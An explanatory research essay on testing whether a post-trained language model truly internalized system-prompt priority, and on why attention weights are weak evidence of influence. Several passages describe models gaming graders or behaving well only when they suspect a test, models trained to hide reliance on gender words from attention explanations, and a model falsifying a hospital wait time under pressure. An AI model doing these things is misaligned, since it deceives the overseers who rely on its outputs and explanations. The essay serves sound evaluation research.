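# Evidence Standards for Claiming That a Trained Model Internalized a Behavior Rather Than a Shortcut

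## What an internalization claim says and which explanations compete with it

After a language model has learned to predict text, its developers usually train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and decline some requests. Researchers studying this further training, called post-training, sometimes conclude that a model has internalized a behavior, such as giving a developer's instructions priority over a user's. This means that the intended reason causes the behavior, which therefore appears wherever that reason applies. The model may instead have learned a shortcut, a cue or rule that produces the same behavior as the intended reason during training but different behavior in some other situations.

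### Two cases of right output for the wrong reason

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play a video game called CoinRun using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever actions lead to reward. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. In every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall, and the agent learned to get there reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent mostly ran past it to the end of the level, dodging obstacles as competently as before.

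The agent had apparently learned to move right, although "move to the wall" would fit the same runs. To tell these apart, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent went through it and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. The failure arose because moving right always led to the coin in the training levels. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the result, and an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level handled coins placed anywhere.

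Success rates need a baseline here. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent still got the coin in 59.13% of levels, but an agent that cycled randomly through rightward moves and jumps got it in 55.50%. Without that comparison, the standard agent's rate might look like partial success.

The second case comes from medicine. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on chest X-rays from two sources, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital. They scored it by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; guessing gives 0.5. The classifier scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two sources, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in the NIH images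 (1.2%), so ranking patients by hospital alone scored 0.861. A network trained to identify the hospital from the image was correct for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from either source.

The researchers then built training sets that differed only in how they split the pneumonia cases between the two hospitals. When the two hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the classifier scored 0.739 on data from those hospitals and 0.732 on data from Indiana. When nearly all the cases came from Mount Sinai, it scored 0.899 and 0.641. A stronger hospital cue raised the score at the original hospitals and lowered it in Indiana. However, Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the margins of error there are wide.

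However, a model can rely on the intended reason and a shortcut at once. The original classifier still scored 0.805 within Mount Sinai, where the hospital's identity carries no information, so it was not only detecting the hospital. Even that score may overstate its ability to detect pneumonia, because X-rays from the wards and the emergency department were also easy to tell apart and had different pneumonia rates.

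### How a language model reads instructions, and how post-training changes it

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, networks built from a stack of similar layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes them in terms of the residual stream, a vector for each token that every layer reads and adds to. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

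The attention part consists of several attention heads working in parallel. For the current token *i*, a head gives itself and each earlier token *j* an attention weight *a*ᵢⱼ between 0 and 1; the weights add up to 1. The head then adds this sum to the residual stream of token *i*:

Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ **x**ⱼ **W**

Here **x**ⱼ is the vector of token *j*, and **W** is a learned matrix specific to the head that determines what the head takes from the tokens it attends to.

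In deployed products, the input usually contains text from more than one party. The developer sets standing rules in the system prompt, and the user makes a request in the user prompt. In an example from *Position is Power* (2025), the developer instructs the model to provide healthy recipes, and the user asks what to cook. The model receives both prompts as one sequence of tokens, with marker tokens showing where each party's text begins.

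Before post-training, a model only predicts text. Given a quiz question, it may well continue with another, because one question often follows another in its training text (*What Broke & Why*, 2026). Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate demonstrations of good responses. Preference training uses comparisons between answers. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and its scores guide the training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on the comparisons directly (Türkoğlu, *Large Language Models*, 2026). Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces human judgment with a program that checks, for instance, whether a mathematical answer is correct.

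All of these methods act on outputs. Two models that produce the same responses for different reasons earn the same reward, so the training signal doesn't favor the intended reason over a shortcut that works equally well.

### What the claim adds to weaker ones

In *HIPO*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained five open models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters to comply with system prompts. Their method maximizes usefulness to the user while keeping average compliance, as scored by another language model, above a set threshold. Compliance improved, and the trained models also put more attention weight on system prompt tokens. Chen and colleagues present this shift in attention as the mechanism behind the improvement.

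A reader could take such results as support for several claims. The weakest is that the behavior improved, which needs only a before-and-after comparison on suitable prompts. Another is that something inside the model changed. This is true of practically any training that works, because a model cannot respond differently to the same input unless its internal computation differs. An attention shift shows only where some of that difference is. A stronger claim is that a particular component, such as a group of attention heads, contributes to the behavior. Supporting that claim requires an intervention, such as disabling the heads and checking whether compliance falls.

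An intervention can show that a component contributes to a behavior without showing whether the behavior rests on a shortcut. If the pneumonia classifier took a shortcut by relying on the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray, disabling the component that detects those tokens would lower its score.

A claim that a model internalized a behavior is a claim about what the behavior depends on. If the claim is true, the behavior should change when only the intended reason changes, and stay the same when only irrelevant cues change. Experiments can test both. For a model trained to prioritize system-prompt instructions, the intended reason is the instruction's source, and the irrelevant cues include its position, its wording and the type of task.

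### Why good scores on training-like data do not settle it

In the data that Chen and colleagues used, the system prompt always precedes the user prompt. A model could therefore learn to favor either text from the system role or whatever text comes first. These two rules give the same result on every training example and differ only when the system prompt doesn't come first.

| | Instruction comes first | Instruction comes later |
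|---|---|---|
| **System role** | Occurs in training; both rules favor it | Absent from training; only the role rule favors it |
| **User role** | Absent from training; only the position rule favors it | Occurs in training; neither rule favors it |

A test set drawn from the same source as the training data has the same two empty cells. Chen and colleagues drew 2,000 prompt pairs at random from one dataset, trained on 1,800 and tested on the other 200. Such a test can expose a model that only memorized its training examples. It cannot show whether the model learned the role rule or the position rule, because both make the same predictions on the test set. A larger test set of the same kind would only measure more precisely how well the model matches those predictions.

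*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example. The researchers trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network could solve this task using the object's shape, its location, or the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller. All three rules pass any test built like the training set. The network had learned location, so its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the objects.

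A critic who finds a possible shortcut still has to show that the model uses it, because the availability of a cue is weak evidence of its use. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted irrelevant cues in post-training data, for example by including a date in every correct answer, and tested 162 checkpoints (saved copies of a model) on broader data. Raising the share of contaminated examples from 10% to 90% often reduced accuracy, but in some arithmetic settings accuracy held steady or rose slightly.

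### The rival explanations

A rival explanation is any explanation other than internalization that predicts the same good results on the tests run so far. At least six are worth considering after post-training, and a different observation would support each.

| Rival explanation | Prediction that sets it apart |
|---|---|
| The model follows a surface cue | When cue and reason point in opposite directions, the behavior goes with the cue |
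| The behavior is confined to training-like contexts | The behavior fades in new formats and task types, although the reason still applies |
| The model pursues what it thinks the grader rewards | A changed belief about the grader's preferences changes the behavior, even against the wishes of user or developer |
| The model behaves well when it suspects a test | The behavior weakens when the same situation carries no signs of a test |
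| The model recites a principle without using it | The model endorses the principle when asked and violates it when acting |
| Training reactivated a behavior the model already had | The starting checkpoint shows the same behavior after a suitable prompt or a small internal nudge |

When a model appears to have internalized system-prompt priority, the best-documented competing explanation is that it relies on surface cues. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data designed to make it prioritize system instructions. They tested it with system prompts that set constraints and user requests that violated them. Either the user message or the system prompt also included an instruction to ignore the constraints. A model that respects roles should refuse when that instruction is in the user message and comply much more often when it is in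 the system prompt, where the constraints were set. After fine-tuning, the refusal rate was almost unchanged when the instruction was in the user message (100% before, 99.8% after), but it rose from 74% to 99.2% when the instruction was in the system prompt. Training had nearly erased the model's existing sensitivity to roles, yet a benchmark that placed such instructions only in user messages would have shown a nearly perfect score.

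In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct to treat user text as data to process, even when it looks like a command. The model became much more resistant to attacks it had never seen, but it still obeyed a user's request for a grammar check, a kind of task that had appeared among the system instructions in training. Swapping the contents of the system and user messages hardly changed its outputs, so the model had been using the type of task to tell the roles apart. Adding swapped examples to the training data helped, but the researchers then found that the model also relied partly on how close text was to the start. Placing general sentences before the key instruction cut accuracy on one attack from 100% to below 50%. Shifting only the instruction's position numbers, with no added words, also made the model follow it less reliably.

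Training data that are too narrow can confine a behavior to training-like contexts, even without any single misleading cue. In one of the arithmetic datasets that Shuieh and colleagues built, every correct answer lay between 1 and 5, so a model could do well by never answering outside that range. Similarly, a model might follow system prompts in short chats but neglect them halfway through a long coding task.

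Two of the competing explanations involve the model's beliefs about its evaluation. One is reward-seeking, a term that *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) uses for behavior that depends on what the model believes its grader rewards. The other is that the model suspects it is being tested. This suspicion affects whether the model behaves well, while a belief about the grader affects which behavior it considers good. A model could have either without the other, so an experiment on one may miss the other entirely.

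Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, compared what models judge to be right with what they do. In one scenario, a hospital's average emergency wait is 38 minutes, and a bonus that pays for three jobs depends on reporting a wait under 30 minutes. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct consistently picked the honest entry when choosing on behalf of Dana, the employee who enters the figure, but entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs when cast as Dana. Across the scenarios that passed screening, it took the action it had judged wrong in about one in five, more often than in matched versions without the pressure. Asking the model only about the principle would not have revealed this gap.

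Reactivation is unusual among these explanations because a reactivated behavior may well follow from the right reason. It undermines the claim that training taught the model the behavior. This matters to anyone who wants to credit a training method, but less to someone deciding whether to deploy the model.

### Making "the model internalized system-prompt priority" testable

The claim as worded is too vague to disprove. If a critic points to a case where the model did not prioritize the system prompt, a defender can reply that they meant a different kind of priority. A testable version specifies the situations it covers, the model or condition used for comparison, the competing explanations to be ruled out, and a threshold that the researchers set before they see the results.

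Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, supply most of the necessary design. They gave 14 open models conflicting instructions in 1,080 scenarios, keeping each instruction's wording fixed and changing only its delivery. This separates an instruction's position in the input, its chat role, and any label in the text that names its source, which a system prompt normally combines. When two conflicting lines shared one message, the first won 72 to 95% of the cases in which the reply followed one of them. An operator's instruction at the start of the system message won only 6 to 17% of its conflicts with a later line in the Qwen 3 models, compared with 63% and 76% in the two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI had trained to rank system and developer messages above user messages.

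With this design, the claim might read as follows:

> After post-training, the model favors an instruction because it arrives in the system role. This claim covers conflicts between two English instructions in formatting, ordering, refusal, tool-use and file-writing tasks. Moving the same labelled text from a user message to the system message, without changing its place in the order, raises the share of decided conflicts in which the model follows it by at least 10 percentage points in every type of task. This gain is at least 10 points larger than the gain in the checkpoint from before post-training.

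This version excludes position and label as explanations, and its last sentence guards against crediting the training with a behavior the model already had. It does not address competing explanations that involve graders, suspected tests or recited principles, which need separate experiments. The thresholds are illustrative.

The gpt-oss models would fail this test. When the instruction came first, putting it in the privileged role (a developer message for these models) raised its share of wins by 11 to 14 points in formatting tasks and by 19 to 26 points in ordering and refusal tasks, but lowered it by 11 to 14 points in tool-use and file-writing tasks. The cause of the reversal is unclear because, in those tasks, the chat format also puts the tool descriptions in the privileged message, next to the instruction. A claim restricted to formatting, ordering and refusal would meet the 10-point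 threshold. If the threshold were 15 points, formatting would fail too.

So much depends on scope and threshold that choosing them after seeing the results can make almost any claim appear supported. Laddha and colleagues explored their data on the Qwen 3 family and wrote down the main findings before computing the same measures on the other two families. Reblitz-Richardson registered the design before any scenario existed and dated every later change. As a positive control, that study also gave each model an explicit order to take the violating action, which established how large a gap the test could detect. Without such a control, a null result may only mean that the test was too weak.

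Researchers should choose the comparison model as carefully as the threshold. The best choice is the checkpoint from immediately before the training in question. If that is unavailable, they can compare two models made by applying different post-training recipes to the same pretrained weights. Reblitz-Richardson found the gap between judgment and action in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but not in Tulu 3, which the research institute Ai2 trained from the same weights, so pretraining alone cannot explain the gap. Laddha and colleagues did not test a gpt-oss checkpoint from before its training on the instruction ranking, so their figures measure how the released models treat the developer role but not how much that training contributed.

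## What attention weights can and cannot show

Attention weights alone don't show how much a piece of text influences a model's answer. Chen and colleagues report that their trained models put more attention on the system prompt, but concluding that the prompt now has more influence on the answer requires a second quantity, which attention plots leave out. The weights can look like a direct record of what a model uses because they attach to visible words and can be plotted as a heat map over the text.

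### A token's effect is its weight times its vector

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write what an attention head adds at token *i* as a sum over the tokens *j* that it can attend to:

**y**ᵢ = Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ *f*(**x**ⱼ), where *f*(**x**) = (**xW**ⱽ + **b**ⱽ) **W**ᴼ

For each token, the head computes a value vector, **xW**ⱽ + **b**ⱽ, and the matrix **W**ᴼ converts it into a change to the residual stream. (The single matrix **W** in the earlier formula combines the two matrices and leaves out the constant **b**ⱽ.) The weight comes from a separate calculation. Token *i* supplies a query vector **q**ᵢ, each token *j* supplies a key vector **k**ⱼ, and

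*a*ᵢⱼ = exp(**q**ᵢ·**k**ⱼ / √*d*) / Σₘ exp(**q**ᵢ·**k**ₘ / √*d*)

where *d* is the number of entries in each of these vectors. Queries and keys determine how much the head takes from a token, while *f* determines what it takes. Training can change either one without the other.

Suppose a head attends to only two tokens, S from the system prompt and U from the user's message, and the output of interest is the score of one possible next word. Each unit of attention to S raises this score by 0.1, and each unit of attention to U raises it by 2.0. Post-training then moves some attention from U to S.

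| | Weight before | Weight after | Push per unit of weight | Effect before | Effect after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **S (system)** | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.085 |
| **U (user)** | 0.20 | 0.15 | 2.0 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

U has most of the effect both times, even though S gets most of the attention. The shift lowers the total from 0.48 to 0.385, because S's larger weight adds only 0.005 while U's smaller weight removes 0.10. The weights in a head add up to 1, so more attention to the system prompt always means less attention to something else, and that loss may affect the output far more than the gain. A paper that described this head as relying more on the system prompt would miss that most of the change came from the reduced attention to U.

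The effect of S can also grow without any change in attention. If training left the weights at 0.80 and 0.20 but doubled S's push from 0.1 to 0.2, the effect of S would rise from 0.08 to 0.16. That gain is sixteen times the gain from the attention shift, but an attention plot would not show it.

Attention weights also have no sign, so they cannot show whether a heavily weighted token pushes toward an answer or away from it. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) derives exact formulas for several kinds of explanation in a classifier with one attention layer. In its sentiment analysis example, attention ranked "popular" as the most important word, but none of the other five methods did. Only two methods, neither based on attention, showed that the word "questionable" counted against a positive verdict.

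Finally, different attention weights can give exactly the same output. If a third token's value vector is the average of those of S and U, a head that puts all its weight on the third token produces the same output as one that splits its weight equally between S and U. Some different weights must give the same output once a text has more tokens than the value vectors have entries, which is common in long prompts.

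### Corrections for vector length, and attention sinks

The simplest correction is to multiply each weight by the length, or norm, of the vector it multiplies in the model. Kobayashi and colleagues did this for BERT, an older transformer that reads text in both directions, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT gave remarkably large weights to punctuation marks, the classification token at the start of the input, and the separator token after each paragraph. After the correction, the contributions of these tokens were generally small. For the separator, weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the two largely cancelled out. For ordinary words, the correlation was only −0.06.

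The same correction showed that BERT had learned to discount common words by generally giving them shorter vectors, which the weights alone do not show. The rank correlation between a word's rarity and its vector's length was 0.75, while the correlation between rarity and average weight was only 0.06.

Vector length is still an imperfect measure because it ignores direction. A long vector may not affect the answer, and two long vectors may cancel each other out. In the worked example, we avoid this problem only by assuming we know how much each token changes the score we care about.

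In current language models, the first token usually attracts a great deal of attention regardless of its meaning, as the separator did in BERT. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's key and value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens. The token still attracts attention because its key points in nearly the same direction as the queries.

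One explanation is that a head often has nothing useful to add, but its weights must still add up to 1, so the weight goes to a token where it does no harm. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) shows that a head that puts all its weight on one token can leave the residual stream unchanged only if that token's value vector is zero, and finds that models with such sinks do learn values close to zero. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) argues that sinks protect the model from over-mixing, in which the vectors of different tokens blend together as they pass through many layers.

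Some sinks may affect the output, however, so whether a given sink is inert has to be measured. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many heads devoted to the sink do little for any particular task, but that removing the first token can badly damage a model that has learned to rely on it. *BOS Summary* (2026), which covers models that process both images and text, cites an analysis arguing that the sink carries global information that shapes the output.

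The first token of the input often falls inside the system prompt, or just before it. If a researcher counts that token as part of the prompt, attention mass on the system prompt rises whenever more heads are idle. Averaging over heads makes this hard to see because heads differ greatly. *Surgery* (2026) reports a strong sink in the first head of layer 32 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a weak one in the first head of layer 1.

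Dangal and Shakya (2026) ran into this problem in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* when they measured how average attention declines with distance. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, attention to the token 80 positions back was about a tenth of attention to the token 5 positions back. At 100 positions, it jumped to 3.7 times the 5-position level because their sampling sometimes made that token the first one in the text. They excluded that distance from the analysis.

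### Attention goes to positions, which hold more than their own words

Even a perfect measure of what a head takes from position *j* would show how much it takes from the *word* at position *j* only in the first layer. In later layers, each position's vector also contains information that earlier layers moved there from other positions.

When a chat model's input begins with the system prompt, information can pass from the system prompt to the user's message but not back, because tokens can only attend to earlier tokens. The vectors at the positions of the user's message may therefore contain a good deal of information from the system prompt. Suppose the system prompt says "Always answer in French" and the user asks for the capital of Peru. An early layer could copy the language requirement into the vectors of the user's question, and a later head could retrieve it from there. An attention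 plot of that later head would show it attending to the user's question, even though it was retrieving an instruction from the system prompt.

Attention mass on the system prompt can miss part of the prompt's influence, so a fall in that mass after training does not necessarily mean that the model depends less on the instruction. Correcting for vector length does not solve this problem, because the vectors themselves mix content from different sources. To trace where the content came from, researchers have to follow it through the layers or intervene on the path it takes.

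### The debate over attention as explanation

Most of what researchers know about this question comes from a dispute that began in 2019 and concerned models much smaller than today's. Each side found weaknesses in the other's position.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mainly studied models that combined a bidirectional LSTM network with a single attention layer. The LSTM read a text word by word in both directions and produced a vector for each word. The attention layer combined these vectors into one, which the model used to make its prediction. The tasks were text classification, question answering, and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

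Jain and Wallace first compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance. The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in the word's input, and leave-one-out measures how much the output changes when the word is deleted. If attention explains predictions, it should rank words in roughly the same order as these measures do. They scored the agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Across datasets, the average ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for gradients and from 0.05 to 0.44 for leave-one-out. In simpler models that did not mix neighboring words before the attention layer, agreement with gradients was much higher, from 0.48 to 0.84.

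For the second test, they kept each trained model's word vectors and replaced its attention weights. Shuffling the weights at random often made little difference. For one negative movie review, the typical change in the predicted probability was 0.006. They also searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals while keeping the output within 0.01 in the classification tasks, and frequently found some close to the maximum possible distance. When a model identified a patient as diabetic from medical notes, however, changing the weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words nearly settle the diagnosis.

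In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) applied a less demanding standard. They asked only whether attention identifies which inputs *to the attention layer* matter, not whether those inputs still correspond to particular words. Their models sorted questions by topic and reviews by rating. They set selected attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and checked whether the model's decision changed.

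Serrano and Smith found that removing the most heavily weighted item usually had a larger effect than removing a random one, which counts in favor of attention. But in the four models they mainly report on, neither removal changed the decision in 84 to 90% of cases. They then removed items in ranked order, starting from the top, until the decision flipped, which should take few removals if the ranking is good. In 10 of the 16 models that mixed information between words before the attention layer, ranking by gradient flipped the decision with fewer removals than ranking by attention in more than half of the test cases. In models without that mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy guide to importance.

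Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the replaced weights. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each text, without changing the part of the model that computes them. No trained model had produced the replacement weights, so they were weak evidence of how any actual model works. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention might be one valid explanation among several. They proposed four tests, using the same type of LSTM model on six two-way classification tasks.

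1. Force all attention weights to be equal. If the model does just as well, the task doesn't need attention, and it is a poor test of what attention explains. Two tasks based on news articles failed this check, and Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped them.
2. Train the same model from eight different random starting points, to see how much attention varies anyway. It was fairly stable for short movie reviews, but it varied widely for patients without diabetes, so large differences found by a search are less striking there.
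3. Transfer the weights to a simpler model that processes each word separately, and see whether they help. If they do, they contain some information about which words matter.
4. Train a complete second model to make the same predictions as the first with attention as different as possible.

The table gives F1 scores for the four remaining tasks. F1 combines the share of positive cases found with the share of positive predictions that are right, and the best score is 1.

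| | Diabetes | Anemia | Short movie reviews | Long movie reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned attention | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple model, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple model, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple model, weights from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
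| Simple model, weights from the second model of test 4 | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

Weights from the LSTM helped the simple model more than weights the simple model learned itself. Weights from the model deliberately trained to have different attention were much worse on three of the four tasks. This is good evidence that ordinary attention captures something real about the text. But test 4 partly supported the critics, because on all four tasks Wiegreffe and Pinter trained models with clearly different attention and practically the same accuracy as the original. Test 3 measures whether the weights are useful to another model, and weights could pass it without accurately describing how the first model reached its decisions.

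Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, went further and trained models to hide their reliance on particular words. They added a penalty to the training objective that grows with the attention given to a forbidden set of words:

penalty = −λ log(1 − total attention on forbidden words)

In one task, BERT had to tell surgeons from other physicians using short biographies, in data where gender was a useful clue. Under normal training, BERT gave words that reveal gender 13.9% of its attention on average and reached 97.2% accuracy. When training penalized attention to these words, their share fell below 0.001%, but accuracy was still 97.2%. Without access to these words, BERT reached only 95.0%.

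The gap between 97.2% and 95.0% is small, so another task in the same paper is more convincing. BERT had to identify a person's gender from a biography, and the labels came from the pronouns alone. Without the pronouns, accuracy was 72.8%. With the pronouns included and attention to them penalized during training, accuracy was 99.9%, even though they received less than 0.001% of the attention. The model could hardly have scored so well without using the pronouns.

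Pruthi and colleagues also showed three graduate students attention heat maps from LSTM models and asked whether gender had influenced each prediction. The students said yes for 66% of predictions shown with normal attention and for none shown with manipulated attention.

The models got around the penalty in at least two ways, which correspond to the two gaps described above. LSTM models moved the information to neighboring words before the attention layer. One such model still identified gender correctly more than 99% of the time when the researchers set all attention to the gender words to zero. A simpler model that could not move information between words made the gender words' vectors longer, so that a tiny weight was enough to pass the information on. Setting those weights to zero reduced its accuracy to about 50%, the same as guessing.

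### What carries over to current language models

Except where they tested BERT, these studies used networks with one or two attention layers on top of a different kind of text encoder, and none tested a chat model. Their correlations and flip rates therefore should not be quoted as facts about current models. Serrano and Smith also warned that counting changed decisions would be too crude a measure for language models, which choose among many thousands of possible next tokens.

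The reasons for the failures do apply to current models. A head still multiplies weights by vectors, and in every layer but the first, those vectors come from positions whose contents earlier layers have mixed. The 2019 results were worst when the network mixed words before the attention layer. The problem also occurs in tasks designed to suit attention. Pandey and Vashisht (2022), in *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, built classification problems in which only a small part of the input matters, and found that training could still produce accurate models whose attention did not reveal that part. Training methods that encourage attention to concentrate on few inputs helped.

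In their results on deception, Pruthi and colleagues show that what a model attends to can differ almost completely from what it relies on. They don't show how often this happens under the usual post-training methods, which reward outputs and put no direct pressure on attention. Their result applies more directly to any method that trains a model to attend to the system prompt. Such training rewards high attention to the system prompt, so that attention is no longer independent evidence that the model uses the instruction.

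### Tests from 2026

Several studies published in 2026 compared attention with the effects of interventions in transformers. Dangal and Shakya come closest to the question of system prompts, because they raised language models' attention to function tokens (articles, prepositions and punctuation marks) and looked for a benefit. There was reason to expect one, since inserting extra commas at clause boundaries had damaged the models' predictions less than inserting random words. They added a constant to the attention score of every function token before the step that turns scores into weights.

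At the strongest setting, average attention to function tokens rose by 16 to 24%. The study also measured the effects on how much context the models lose with distance, with these results:

| Model | Effect of the added attention |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | No significant effect |
| Llama 3.2 1B | No significant effect |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Harm, up to 5.03 points, from only two runs |
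| OPT-1.3B | Gain of 1.6 points on average at 10–30 tokens, loss of 0.3 points at 40–90 tokens |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that function tokens help through the information that their vectors accumulate, and that extra attention to them adds little. This fits the formula, but all four models they tested are small and had no post-training. The increase in attention was also large in relative terms but tiny in absolute terms. In Llama 3.2 1B, average attention per token rose from 0.0112 to 0.0139. The researchers checked the increase only at a distance of 5 tokens, so they cannot be sure that it also occurred at the longer distances where they found nothing. They also applied the same constant to every head in every layer, so harmful changes in some heads could easily have hidden a useful change in another. The result is therefore a good argument against treating average attention as a way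 to control behavior. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen if training increased attention in a few well-chosen heads.

Another of their experiments is weaker evidence than they suggest. They asked models to recall one of four facts, and at a distance of 80 tokens OPT-1.3B did much better than Llama 3.2 1B (84.0% against 58.5%). They describe this as the opposite of what one would predict from attention. But attention also fell less with distance in OPT-1.3B, by 82% compared with 90%, so the model that kept more attention recalled more.

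*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (Konda, 2026) reports a clearer mismatch in a much simpler model. Konda trained a two-layer transformer with about 500,000 parameters on elliptic curves, a family of equations studied in number theory. The model receives 128 numbers computed from a curve and predicts with about 99% accuracy whether the curve's rank, a measure of how rich its set of rational solutions is, is 0 or 1. Konda then used activation patching, which copies an internal vector from one run into another and measures how much the output changes.

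| Input number | Patching effect | Attention from one first-layer head |
|---|---|---|
| 31st | 0.034 (largest) | under 0.01 |
| 13th | 0.031 | 0.095 |
| 19th | 0.022 | 0.029 |
| 11th | under 0.01 | 0.101 |

The 31st number had the largest effect but received almost no attention, while the 11th received the most attention of any number in the table but had very little effect. Even the largest effect closed only 3.4% of the gap between the two runs, so the exact order may not be very stable. Attention did reflect the overall pattern, however. In theory, the numbers at prime positions largely determine the others, and 198 of the 200 first-layer heads in 50 separately trained models attended more to prime positions than to the rest.

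Two other studies found the same kind of mismatch in models less like ordinary chat models. Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, examined a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. Two heads in its first layer concentrated their attention equally sharply. Removing one shifted predictions by 0.076 standard deviations, about five times as much as removing any other head in the model, while removing the other had almost no effect. These figures come from one of two artificial datasets, so they may not hold for TabPFN in general.

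Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, studied a 0.6-billion-parameter language model with an unusual design called block attention residuals. The weights in this design run over earlier stages of the network instead of over tokens, so the comparison with ordinary attention is only an analogy. Javadov set the weight of one source at a time to zero, rescaled the others, and measured how much the log-probability of the correct answer fell. In the feed-forward parts, removing the current state, which had 60% of the weight, lowered it by 1.25, while removing the original token vectors, which had 23%, lowered it by 6.38. The most recently completed block of layers had about 9% of the weight, and removing it had no detectable effect. The model may have compensated using its other sources, and it answered only 54% of the four-way questions correctly even with all sources intact.

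### What attention alone can support

The best reason to examine attention is that only attention moves information between tokens in a transformer. If a system prompt affects an answer, some heads must have carried its content forward, and the weights show which tokens each head could have drawn information from. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, therefore recommend using attention to form hypotheses and then testing them by removing heads.

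Hypotheses formed from attention weights are often worth testing. Picking the two most selective heads in TabPFN's first layer would have identified the head that mattered most, along with one that didn't matter. In a later layer, that important head's attention was most concentrated exactly where patching it had the largest effect. In a model with thousands of heads, testing a short list with some false leads takes much less work than testing every head.

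| Statement | Is attention enough? |
|---|---|
| On these prompts, this head gave 85% of its weight to the system prompt | Yes, this is a direct measurement |
| The same head gave more weight to the system prompt after training | Yes, if the prompts and the counted tokens are the same |
| This head could have moved information from the system prompt to the answer | Yes, if the weight is above zero |
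| This head took little from the system prompt | Only together with the vectors, since a small weight can go with a long vector |
| The system prompt had more influence on the answer after training | No, this needs a change to the prompt or to the routes that carry it |
| This head helps to produce the trained behavior | No, this needs an intervention on the head |
| The model follows the instruction because the developer gave it | No, this needs tests that separate the source from other cues |

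Better measurements of attention would not show whether a model favors the system role or favors whatever comes first, because either kind of model would attend to a system prompt at the start of the input.

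## How to check an attention shift reported after post-training

These questions help to judge whether a reported rise in attention to the system prompt is reliable, which depends on how the researchers measured it.

1. Which tokens, heads and layers went into the average? Averaging over every head can hide a large change in a few of them, and picking certain heads can inflate a small change. If the counted text includes the first token of the input, idle heads add to the total.
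2. Did both models read the same text? Attention depends on the text, and a trained model usually writes different replies. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring before the reply starts or by feeding both models the same reply.
3. How large is the change in absolute terms, and how large is it relative to the starting value?
4. What do the error margins cover? Margins over prompts show whether two particular checkpoints differ. Only repeated training runs show whether the method reliably produces the shift.
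5. Does a model trained for some other purpose show the same shift? If it does, the shift may be a side effect of further training in general.
6. Did the training target attention? If it did, a shift shows only that the training reached its target.
7. Did the researchers then change the attention, or disable the heads involved, and check whether the behavior changed?

### HIPO: a shift of half a percentage point

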